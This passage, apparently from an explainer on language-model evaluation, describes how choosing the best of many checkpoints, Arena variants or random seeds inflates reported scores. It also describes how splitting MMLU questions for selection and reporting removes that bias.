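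Choosing by the preference score instead exaggerates the gain. Messing cites a report that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the top scorer. In a simulation with 4,676 Arena comparisons, picking the best of 27 equally good variants raised the rating by 45 points with human voters and 56 with a single judge model. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the increase to 32 points. The MMLU score of a checkpoint chosen this way is less biased, since random error in the judge's ratings is mostly unrelated to random error on multiple-choice questions.

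Seeds are a different problem because some runs really do produce better models. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found large differences between seeds on small datasets, where some runs failed to learn the task. A developer who keeps the best run may have a better model, but its score is higher than the average across runs, which is what someone repeating the recipe once should expect.

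The developer can remove the bias from lucky scores by choosing a checkpoint on one half of the MMLU questions and reporting its score on the other half. This raises the paired standard error in the worked case from 0.25 to 0.36 points. To estimate how much the method reduces capability, the developer would also have to fix the stopping point in advance and report every seed.
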